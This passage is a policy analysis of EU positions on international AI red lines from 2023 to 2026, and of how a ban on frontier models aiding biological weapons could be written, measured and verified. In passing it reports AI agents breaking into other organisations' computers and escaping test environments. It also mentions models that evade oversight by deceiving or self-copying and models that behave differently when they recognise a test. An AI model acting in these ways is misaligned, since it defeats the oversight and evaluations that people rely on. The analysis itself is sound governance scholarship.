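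The weight of an EU statement also depends on who makes it. A statement on behalf of the EU and its member states has to suit all 27 governments, so it is usually cautious. The Commission's president can go further in a speech but cannot commit the governments to a treaty. The Parliament can ask for almost anything because its resolutions on international agreements are not binding.

### Bletchley and Seoul

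On 1 November 2023, at a summit on AI safety in England, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories, including the United States and China, warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, but set no limit on what a model may do.

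France, Germany and Italy also signed the declaration. Less than three weeks later, they argued in a joint non-paper that the risks of AI lie in how people apply it. That is hard to reconcile with the declaration, which attributes the danger to the models' capabilities. But the declaration was not binding, and binding rules might have cost their companies a good deal of money.

At the same summit, the EU and a smaller group of governments supported a plan to work with the leading developers to test new frontier models before and after release. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked for internationally accepted testing standards and a procedure to report every significant incident.

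The EU went further in Seoul in May 2024, when it and ministers from 27 countries issued a statement agreeing to work on identifying thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe without appropriate safeguards. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China did not join the statement.

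A threshold of this kind could be the basis for a conditional prohibition, but the ministers did not say what should happen when a model crosses one. In Seoul, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google and France's Mistral, went further. Each promised to define intolerable risks and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The companies would set those thresholds themselves, as they later did under the EU's Code of Practice.

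The ministers had hoped to discuss proposals for shared thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The EU and about 60 countries signed a declaration there on inclusive and sustainable AI, but it contained no thresholds.

### A treaty that mentions bans

The EU has also signed a binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Commission signed it for the EU in September 2024, on the day it opened for signature. The convention requires governments to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

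Article 16 of the convention requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or other measures for "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with those principles. A government can comply by considering a ban and deciding against it. The clause covers uses, like most of the AI Act's prohibitions, so it does not require a government to consider banning a model for what it can do.

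On 11 March 2026 the Parliament approved the EU's conclusion of the convention, a step in the EU's internal procedure for joining (CADE, *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention*, 2026). The vote was 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This shows that a large majority in the Parliament will support a binding AI treaty, at least one that requires little beyond existing EU law.

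### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety organised it with a policy organisation called The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. They set governments a deadline of the end of 2026.

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two European signatories are Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister who wrote a 2024 report on the EU's single market. They signed as individuals, and no EU institution or member state appears to have endorsed the call.

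The short text leaves the choice of red lines to governments. The organisers explained separately that a line could limit either how people use AI or how AI systems behave, and gave examples of both. The EU already has rules on many of those examples.

| Example from the organisers | Closest EU rule |
|---|---|
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Article 5 bans social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by the police |
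| AI that passes itself off as a human | Companies must tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command | None in the AI Act, which excludes military systems |
| AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction | Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risk |
| AI that copies or greatly improves itself without human permission | The same duty |
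| AI that people cannot shut down | The same duty |

The EU could therefore have supported a red line on social scoring without changing its law, but an international ban on releasing models that help with weapons of mass destruction would have gone beyond the Act.

### July 2026: the EU speaks at the United Nations

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than six months before the Global Call's deadline. All UN members could take part, so the meeting was an obvious opportunity to support red lines. Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital policy department, spoke for the EU and its member states.

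The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) contains the full speech. Viola did not mention red lines. The closest he came was saying that EU law intervenes only "where the risk is too high or unacceptable". "Unacceptable" is the usual term for the risks behind the Article 5 bans, but he was describing the EU's own law and did not propose that other countries adopt similar ones.

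Viola acknowledged that frontier AI was reaching abilities that had been unimaginable a few months or even weeks earlier. He warned against a "race to the bottom" in which developers pursue progress at any cost. His examples of danger included harm to children, attacks on power grids, and the threat to artists and journalists. He presented biotechnology only as an opportunity, for instance to design new proteins, and did not mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

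He mainly asked for better evidence. He complained that governments were basing decisions on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure, and he wanted the UN's new scientific panel on AI to provide independent facts. He also said recent developments in frontier AI had shown the need to share information quickly and prepare across borders.

This was a reasonable position for 27 governments that disagreed about AI policy. Better evidence would also help with red lines, since nobody can enforce a limit on a capability without a way to measure it. But the speech effectively gave no answer to the Global Call.

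### September 2026: "to pace the frontier"

The EU's tone changed after a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the advance of AI models. Two days later, The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* reported the EU's answer that AI companies must prove they comply with safety rules to operate in the EU. That sounds stricter than the Act, which requires no prior approval.

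On 16 September, von der Leyen went further in her State of the Union address, where the Commission's president sets out plans to the Parliament each year. She said models in development would allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that adversaries would soon have them. She also worried about AI that can help build more capable versions of itself. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* reports that she treated the cases of agents escaping their test environments as an early sign of worse to come.

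She then said that the heads of the most advanced companies had told the EU it was time "to slow down on the self-recursive models" and "to pace the frontier". *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her conclusion: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

This is the clearest support for a slower pace from any leader of an EU institution, but it is narrower than some headlines suggested. She was talking mainly about self-improving AI, not frontier models in general. The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) reports that she would invite "the main frontier labs" to discuss how the EU could support "ongoing industry efforts". She did not propose a law or treaty to slow them down, so the companies would decide for themselves how much to slow down.

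She wanted the EU to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on testing models, verification, early warning and AI security. Any enforceable international limit would need verification, which means checking that companies or governments are doing what they claim. She did not mention such a limit, and she called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place".

Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting with the laboratories, and by early December there seem to have been no reports that it had taken place. The Commission may have held private talks, as it did in July after the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, but it has not announced any agreement on pace.

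### How people reacted to the speech

Members of the Parliament had mixed reactions, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Sceptics pointed out that most leading AI developers are outside Europe. This is a strong objection if "pacing the frontier" means telling laboratories in California what to research, but it is weaker against joint testing, because most of those laboratories also want to sell their models in the EU.

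Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 had called for a six-month pause, told Soares and Jahangir that the president had been "unusually direct" about the risks. But he thought Brussels still lacked "clear red lines" and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also wanted to know what Europe would do about a system if nobody could show that it was under meaningful human control.

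Cori Crider, director of the Future of Tech Institute, disliked hearing Amodei's language copied "almost wholesale". She had a point, because if the EU supports slowing down at the companies' request, its support may weaken when they change their minds. Still, the companies know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, so it would be odd for a government to ignore their warnings.

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which studies lobbying, accused the Commission of praising guardrails while working with the technology industry to weaken digital rules. He was referring to lobbying over the Digital Omnibus. On frontier models, his criticism is only partly fair, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept the main duties for models with systemic risk.

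### October 2026: existing tools and arms control

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, was less alarmed than von der Leyen. In October she said the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). She argued that the Act could keep up with new developments because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

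Virkkunen's defense of the Act does not rule out a treaty. But her confidence is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that the Act does not apply during testing, when some of the worst incidents had happened.

The Parliament debated global AI governance on 22 October. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, spoke for the Commission. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that he wanted more joint work on evaluation, verification, peer review and AI security. He listed forums where governments already discuss AI, including the G7, the United Nations and the network of national AI safety institutes. His approach was close to the second half of von der Leyen's speech, but he did not repeat her call to slow down.

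Several members of the Parliament wanted more than this, and some compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, asked for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" like past arms control treaties. It would turn the G7's voluntary Hiroshima process into binding rules and include the United States and China. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, wanted the EU to convene a global forum with the same two countries.

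Axel Voss made the most concrete proposal, an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Companies would have to test AI systems before putting them on the market, report incidents and accept liability. If a failed test kept a system off the market, the testing requirement would be a conditional prohibition. Voss belongs to the centre-right, and in 2023 he had opposed putting text generators on the high-risk list.

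Members disagreed more about regulation inside the EU. The Greens and Socialists did not trust companies to police themselves, and Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to Amodei's essay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the Omnibus, accused both groups of living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind. She argued that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules.

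### The resolution of 12 November

Three weeks later, the Parliament adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The Brussels Times reports that members wanted the EU to lead efforts towards an international agreement, along the lines of nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies that affect global security and society. The Parliament's constitutional affairs committee had backed the idea in October.

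The resolution dealt mainly with how AI affects the EU's institutions, elections and fundamental rights, and it proposed a new administrative unit to help the Parliament's committees study such questions. The 405 members were voting on the whole text, so the result does not show how many would support a ban on particular models. TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* notes that the resolution is not binding and reports that members wanted safeguards that would not hold back innovation or competitiveness.

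The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation could mean several things. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors check their civilian nuclear facilities. In return, these countries may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep theirs but have promised to negotiate on disarmament.

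An AI treaty that copied the first part would prohibit capabilities. For example, governments might agree to ban building any model that can copy itself and resist being shut down. A treaty that copied only the inspections would be closer to the joint evaluation that the Commission already supports. Press accounts of the resolution do not make clear which of these the Parliament had in mind.

Members probably did not want to copy the treaty's division between countries. Applied to AI, that division would let the United States and China keep their most advanced models while Europe promised not to build any. In the same resolution, the Parliament asked the EU to "scale up European technology" and achieve "strategic autonomy" in AI.

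### Leaders and ministers discuss AI

The day after the vote, EU leaders met informally in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. They heard from Hinton, who had signed the Global Call, and from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports no decision on international limits. Von der Leyen talked afterwards about how many businesses used AI and how much Europe needed to invest. The leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027, five weeks after the Global Call's deadline.

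The UN Secretary-General also set a later date. According to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), the Secretary-General's 24 November appeal gave governments until late 2027 to establish the safeguards.

Von der Leyen's own emphasis had shifted by then. In September she said Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. On 30 November she said Europe might be behind in building frontier models and "we need to speed up here", as Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* reports. She feared that foreign suppliers could otherwise decide which models Europeans get to use.

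The two speeches do not strictly contradict each other, since the EU could ask the leading laboratories to be careful with self-improving AI while helping European companies catch up in ordinary uses. But an American laboratory might reasonably wonder whether Europe wanted frontier AI to be safer or just wanted time to catch up. In a video message on 3 December, reported by Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026), she asked for clear rules and human control but again talked mostly about using AI.

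The EU's digital ministers met in Brussels on 1 December. Amodei had just published another essay calling for a slower pace and new safety laws. Anthropic had also announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems that two new encryption standards depend on, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting.

Hungary took the strongest position. Its technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, wanted the EU to take a common position and initiate an international agreement. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that his government had circulated a discussion paper in October proposing an EU "Frontier AI Safety Team" that could slow or stop the development of models it judged too risky. Hungary also wanted to require frontier laboratories to admit outside evaluators. The plan comes close to a conditional prohibition. Unlike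 under the Code of Practice, a public authority would decide when a risk was unacceptable.

The three governments that had resisted rules for foundation models in 2023 no longer had an obvious common position:

- France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said Europe should play an important role in creating a framework for AI safety. She rejected the view that safety was a matter only for other parts of the world. She did not ask for a ban in the published remarks.
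- Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that Europe needed to catch up with the leaders in advanced AI models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.
- The reports of the meeting do not mention Italy, whose current position on an international agreement is unclear.

France's remarks are quite different from the non-paper, in which the three governments wanted companies to regulate themselves. Wildberger's are closer to what German ministers said in 2023. But brief comments on the way into a meeting are weak evidence of a government's policy, and either country could support international safety rules while promoting its own developers.

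Other ministers had different priorities. Estonia's Liisa-Ly Pakosta wanted a global understanding of new risks such as AI propaganda and autonomous weapons. Poland's Dariusz Standerski asked for more investment and automated defences against cyberattacks. Virkkunen talked about coordinating cybersecurity between governments and industry.

### Slower pace, evaluation or prohibition?

| Date | Who | Slower pace | International evaluation | Prohibition |
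|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The EU at Bletchley | No | Yes | No |
| May 2024 | The EU in Seoul | No | Yes, including work on risk thresholds | No |
| July 2026 | The EU and its member states at the UN | No, but a warning against progress at any cost | Independent evidence, no specific plan for tests | No |
| 16 September 2026 | Von der Leyen | Yes, for self-improving AI, led by companies | Yes, with Canada, the UK and others | No |
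| 22 October 2026 | Síkela, for the Commission | No | Yes | No |
| 12 November 2026 | The Parliament | Not clear | Probably, as part of a non-proliferation model | Possibly |
| 1 December 2026 | Hungary | Yes | Yes, by outside evaluators | Yes, for models judged too risky |

The EU's institutions are open to international prohibitions in principle. In September 2018 the Parliament voted 566 to 47 for a resolution urging governments to start negotiating a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In UN talks on these weapons, the EU has since supported banning those that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the others.

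That demand resembles Article 5 more than a limit on frontier models, because it would ban one use of a technology and leave the same technology legal in a delivery drone. Campaigners could describe the act they opposed, a machine choosing and killing people without human control, and had spent years building support for a ban.

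## December 2026: what the Act's design implies for EU support of frontier red lines

Supporters of an international ban on dangerous frontier capabilities can cite precedents in EU law. Article 5 shows that legislators will ban some AI products outright, Article 93 lets the Commission take a model off the market, and the deepfake ban became law about seven months after the first Grok images. Ursula von der Leyen made a similar argument in September, saying that the EU's AI rules put Europe in a position to shape global efforts, according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026).

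Opponents can reply that the EU has twice chosen duties over bans for models. It would also be asking other countries for a ban it has not enacted, and few of the developers affected are European.

### How far the precedents go

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classifies the AI prohibitions of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, not including the United States and China. It counts drafts and non-binding guidance. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. No prohibition defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

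They also classify 90% of the EU's prohibitions as conditional. Their category probably covers more than bans that depend on missing safeguards, since many Article 5 bans have exceptions or apply only if harm is likely. Still, the figure weakens the claim that Article 5 reflects a preference for absolute bans.

Article 93 is a better precedent for removing a frontier model from the market, but the Commission has not announced any use of it. The article also doesn't specify which capabilities would justify removal, and governments would have to agree on those in a treaty.

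The deepfake ban is the closest precedent for a frontier red line, because it can make a general image generator illegal for lacking safeguards even if its maker forbids sexual deepfakes. But legislators acted after thousands of them had appeared. A red line on biological weapons would have to come before the first attack, when there are no victims whose cases could persuade reluctant governments.

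### Has the EU already said no?

No institution proposed a capability ban in the 2023 negotiations or the 2026 amendments, so the EU did not consider and reject one in either. The recital in the deepfake ban that protects the development of image-generating abilities was a more deliberate choice, but it concerns abilities with many harmless uses.

The objection about consistency is politically fair, since an American negotiator could ask why the EU wants a treaty against releasing models that it allows on its own market. The Commission could answer by proposing the same limit for the AI Act alongside the treaty. Few other governments could claim to have gone further. Schwab and colleagues found that no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills in the United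 States and Britain would ban superintelligent AI, but these are not yet precedents.

The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) reports experts' view that the EU could draw leverage from its market size and regulatory strength, although most frontier development happens elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how far this leverage reaches. A company can sell the same model everywhere and produce extra paperwork only for Europe, so EU rules may change little abroad. On the other hand, the Code of Practice mostly requires safety measures in the model itself, and making a separate model for each market is expensive.

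A company could also stop selling in Europe, a possibility raised by participants in a 2025 expert meeting, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. Withdrawal would do little to protect Europeans from biological weapons, because a pathogen made with a model sold only in America could still reach them. The EU therefore has a good reason to want an international limit, but less to bargain with.

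### What the EU may negotiate

The EU can join an international agreement only if its founding treaties give it the power. Article 216(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists four grounds. The most relevant covers agreements "likely to affect common rules or alter their scope", where "common rules" means existing EU legislation. Under Article 3(2), the EU's power is exclusive to the extent that an agreement may affect such rules, so member states may not join on their own unless the EU authorises them.

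The principle comes from a 1971 judgment on road transport. The Court of Justice held that once the EU has common rules, member states may no longer make international commitments that affect those rules. Passing a law for its own market can therefore give the EU the power to negotiate international agreements.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a recent example. The Commission negotiated it on that fourth ground, according to a document from the Council of the EU. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) explains that the convention overlaps with much of the AI Act and might affect the Act's rules, so the EU had exclusive competence and only the EU should join. The EU has since ratified the convention, as CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* reports. Because it joined in place of 27 countries, it wants 27 votes in the body that oversees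 the convention.

A treaty against releasing models that help with biological weapons would overlap with Chapter V of the AI Act, which allows such models on the market if their providers meet its duties. The treaty would change that rule, so the EU would probably have exclusive competence over this part of the treaty. The EU does not need its own ban first to have that competence, because the existing duties are common rules too. But the outcome is not automatic, because the Council insisted that each future AI agreement needs its own assessment.

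Article 218 sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission recommends negotiations, and the Council authorises them and can give instructions.
2. The Commission negotiates, unless the agreement is mainly about foreign and security policy.
3. The Council decides whether to sign.
4. The Parliament must consent if the agreement covers a field in which it normally legislates jointly with the Council, such as the single market.
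5. The Council concludes the agreement, which then binds the EU institutions and the member states.

The Council usually decides by qualified majority, so France, Germany and Italy would need only one ally to block a treaty, just as they needed only one in 2023.

National security remains each member state's own responsibility under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. In its decision on the AI convention, the Council told the Commission not to discuss national security activities at the convention's meetings. A red-line treaty that covered military laboratories would therefore probably need the member states as parties alongside the EU, and each would have to ratify it. If the treaty were mainly about security policy, a single government could normally block it in the Council.

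The EU could more easily join a treaty limited to commercial releases, but that treaty would leave out governments' own models. It is also less clear whether the EU would have exclusive competence over unreleased models, because the AI Act largely excludes research and testing before release.

The Global Call asks for a political agreement, which might not be legally binding. Even if it isn't, the Commission would need the Council's approval to sign it. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council had not approved the signing.

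### What counts as serious help?

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that governments define a red line by first agreeing on a clearly acceptable case and a clearly unacceptable one, then using further cases to narrow the grey area between them. A model should clearly be allowed to explain how viruses infect cells, but not to guide a beginner through making a weapon. Helping a student find out why a laboratory experiment failed is harder to classify, because the same skill could help with either medicine or a weapon.

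In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about red lines for AI that improves AI. One warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it captures the danger people fear. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Making red lines concrete is less of a problem for biological weapons than for self-improvement, since people at least agree on the outcome they want to prevent.

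Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, show how much a definition would have to specify. Most of them worked at Amazon, which develops its own models. They asked non-experts to plan attacks on paper and measured "uplift", the improvement from using a model. For biology, a non-expert had completed at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. The planned attacks were meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

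One group of participants used only public tools such as a search engine, and another could also use the model from the start. A third wrote plans without the model on the first day and used it to revise them on the second. This let the researchers distinguish the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one.

The plans sometimes contained expert-level instructions, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A law against models that give expert-level instructions might therefore have banned the model for its biological abilities, while a law that required material uplift would not have. The researchers tested the model before release, so the results do not describe the product customers received.

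Legislators would also have to choose what to compare the model with. Gupta and colleagues used the public tools available at the time, while OpenAI's policy uses those available in 2021. The developer of the Beam model compared it with an openly released model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because Beam adds almost nothing to what the open model offers.

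The third method may accurately describe the effect of one more release, but it would be a dangerous basis for a red line. Every openly released model would lower the standard for the next, so a series of small steps could make very dangerous abilities legal. A fixed baseline avoids this but becomes less realistic each year.

### Can anyone measure and verify it?

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat a biological attack as a series of stages that must all succeed. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the previous ones:

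P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose there are six stages and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each. The overall chance is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If a model raises two stages that depend mainly on information to 90%, the total becomes 0.5⁴ × 0.9², or about 5.1%. If one of the practical laboratory stages has only a 5% chance, the same help raises the total from about 0.16% to 0.5%.

The model roughly triples the risk in both cases, but the actual danger differs tenfold. Most existing tests cover the information stages, and some of the later stages with the greatest potential consequences have no agreed AI tests. Anterola and colleagues therefore concluded that the evidence was too thin to set a numerical limit for biology.

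The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is similarly cautious, saying it is unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. It notes that studies of how AI affects real weapons development are rare, expensive, and constrained by law and ethics.

These are strong objections to a precise biological limit, but companies already make decisions without that precision. In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, as having crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI later did the same with GPT-5 while saying it had no definitive evidence. Both companies acted because they could not rule out the danger, and a law could require developers to do the same.

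Anterola and colleagues find that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their lower biological thresholds in similar terms, as the point where a model significantly helps people with limited expertise or resources. Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its threshold. Such a threshold can reasonably trigger extra safeguards, but it is too vague to justify a heavy fine.

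Hacking ability is easier to test. Anterola and colleagues compare two models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified it as "High" risk and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy set no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no formal requirement. A common rule could have covered both models by requiring stronger safeguards for any model that completed the attack at all within a set computing budget.

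Verification is the weakest part of the case for red lines. Even the OECD.AI post, which supports them, concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. Users keep finding ways around safeguards, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to Schwab and colleagues, independent evaluators complain that developers give them inconsistent access and only days to do their work.

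The EU has some of the necessary institutions. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in 11 of their 20 jurisdictions, but only the AI Office had the power to act on its findings. It has also hired METR to help assess loss-of-control risks. This may be enough to check a model on the European market, but not an unreleased model in another country. Researchers are developing ways to verify how much computing power a developer used without revealing the model's weights. That would help inspectors find large training runs, but not determine what the resulting model can do.

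### One limit in three forms

Suppose the EU wants a rule against models that give beginners serious help with biological weapons. It could write the rule in three ways:

- **Absolute ban:** "No one may place on the market a general-purpose AI model that can give a person without specialist training serious help in making a biological weapon."
- **Ban unless safeguards are present:** "No one may place such a model on the market unless the provider has shown that its safeguards reliably prevent unauthorised people from getting that help."
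- **Provider-set tier:** "Each provider must define the level of such help that it considers unacceptable, and may not release a model above that level until its safeguards make the risk acceptable."

The first form would need more than another item in Article 5, because that article currently covers only AI systems. The third form resembles the Code of Practice but would be binding.

Suppose a company tests a model with 300 volunteers, all beginners in biology, who each write a plan. Experts judge 4 of 100 plans workable when the writers have only a search engine, 12 of 100 when they have the model with its safeguards off, and 5 of 100 when the safeguards are on. These numbers are invented, and a workable plan on paper is still far from a weapon.

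Under the absolute ban, only the 12 percent figure matters. The regulator would argue that tripling the number of workable plans is serious help. The company would reply that the measured increase was 8 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7, so the true increase might be very small. If the regulator won, the model would be illegal even for vetted vaccine researchers, and better safeguards would not make it legal.

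An absolute ban could also cover many existing models. If regulators accepted the companies' own precautionary classifications, a ban set at the lower biological threshold would cover Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and several of their successors. A higher threshold would cover fewer. With either threshold, companies would have a reason to test less thoroughly for the banned capability, because finding it could force the product off the market.

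Under the conditional ban, the company must show that its safeguards work. The filtered model added only 1 percentage point, but the margin of error is about 6 points, so the real increase could be almost 7. This is weak evidence that the safeguards work, and the company would need either more than 800 people in each group, which would reduce the margin to about 2 points, or other good evidence, such as the results of experts trying to break the safeguards.

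The outcome in this case depends on who bears the burden of proof, because the study shows neither that the filtered model is safe nor that it is dangerous. The final deepfake ban probably puts that burden on the authority, so copying its wording would leave the filtered model on the market. The Parliament's draft put the burden on the company, which would suit biological weapons better.

A company that published the model's weights would probably break the conditional ban, because users could remove the safeguards. The condition would therefore come close to banning open release of models with this ability, which would worry European developers that release open models, such as Mistral.

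The provider-set tier gives different results for different companies. One company might consider it unacceptable for a model to double the number of workable plans, so it would have to add safeguards. Another might set its limit at 25 workable plans in 100 and release the same model without safeguards.

Existing tiers leave plenty of room for this. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes two tiers from Meta's policy, one for medium-impact weapons used by people with low or moderate skills and one for high-impact biological weapons used by skilled people. It notes that its tests do not cover every ability that might help in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider a score of 10% on defining its thresholds in numbers. A company can also drop a category of risk before setting a threshold for it, as Anthropic did with cyberattacks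 in 2026.

| Form | What it would catch | Who must prove what | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | Every released model with the ability, whatever its safeguards | The regulator, that the model can give serious help | Tests with the safeguards switched off |
| Ban unless safeguards are present | Models with weak safeguards, and probably any with openly published weights | The provider, that its safeguards work | Attempts to get past the safeguards, and incident reports |
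| Provider-set tier | Models above the company's own limit | The regulator, that the company broke its own rule | Comparing the company's promises with its test results and decisions |

Regulators could enforce the third form soonest, because the companies have already written down their limits. Participants in The Future Society's meeting recommended holding companies to those commitments. For the other two forms, the law should name the body that does the testing. Schwab and colleagues found that 56% of prohibitions did not specify who would detect a breach, rising to 69% (27 of 39) among absolute bans.

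The conditional ban is the most promising of the three. It sets one standard for every company without outlawing useful models that have good safeguards. It is also close to what some campaigners want. The OECD.AI post gives the example of requiring AI systems to refuse unauthorised users who ask for detailed help with biological weapons. The EU could therefore support such a red line without asking anyone to ban the underlying ability.

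### Would such a ban last?

The EU's earlier technology bans tended to last when they were narrow, stayed in force by default, and had a justification that did not depend on safety data. It also helped if the people who wanted to lift them had little influence inside the EU.

A conditional ban on help with biological weapons could be narrow enough, because biologists could keep using capable models and companies could sell them with safeguards. An absolute ban would be more like the GMO moratorium, because it would stop useful products as well as harmful ones. If legislators put either ban in the AI Act, it would remain until they agreed to repeal it. However, the testing standard would need regular updates, and companies could lobby to weaken the standard each time.

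The justification for banning models that could help make biological weapons is unusually strong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites the treaties against biological weapons, chemical weapons and anti-personnel landmines as examples of treating a risk as intolerable rather than managing it. All EU member states belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, so they would not have to debate again whether biological weapons are acceptable. But the convention distinguishes weapons from peaceful research by purpose, and a general-purpose model can be used for both. Governments would therefore still need safety data to decide which models the ban covers, even if they didn't need it to justify the ban.

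The condition on commercial interests is the hardest to meet. Few frontier developers are European, but many European businesses want to use frontier models, much as livestock farmers wanted imported GM soya. In November von der Leyen called access to the most advanced models "a question of geopolitical power", as Yeni Şafak reported. If a ban kept the best models out of Europe, companies that had never developed a frontier model would soon ask for exceptions. They would have much less reason to object to a rule that let them use the same models with effective safeguards.
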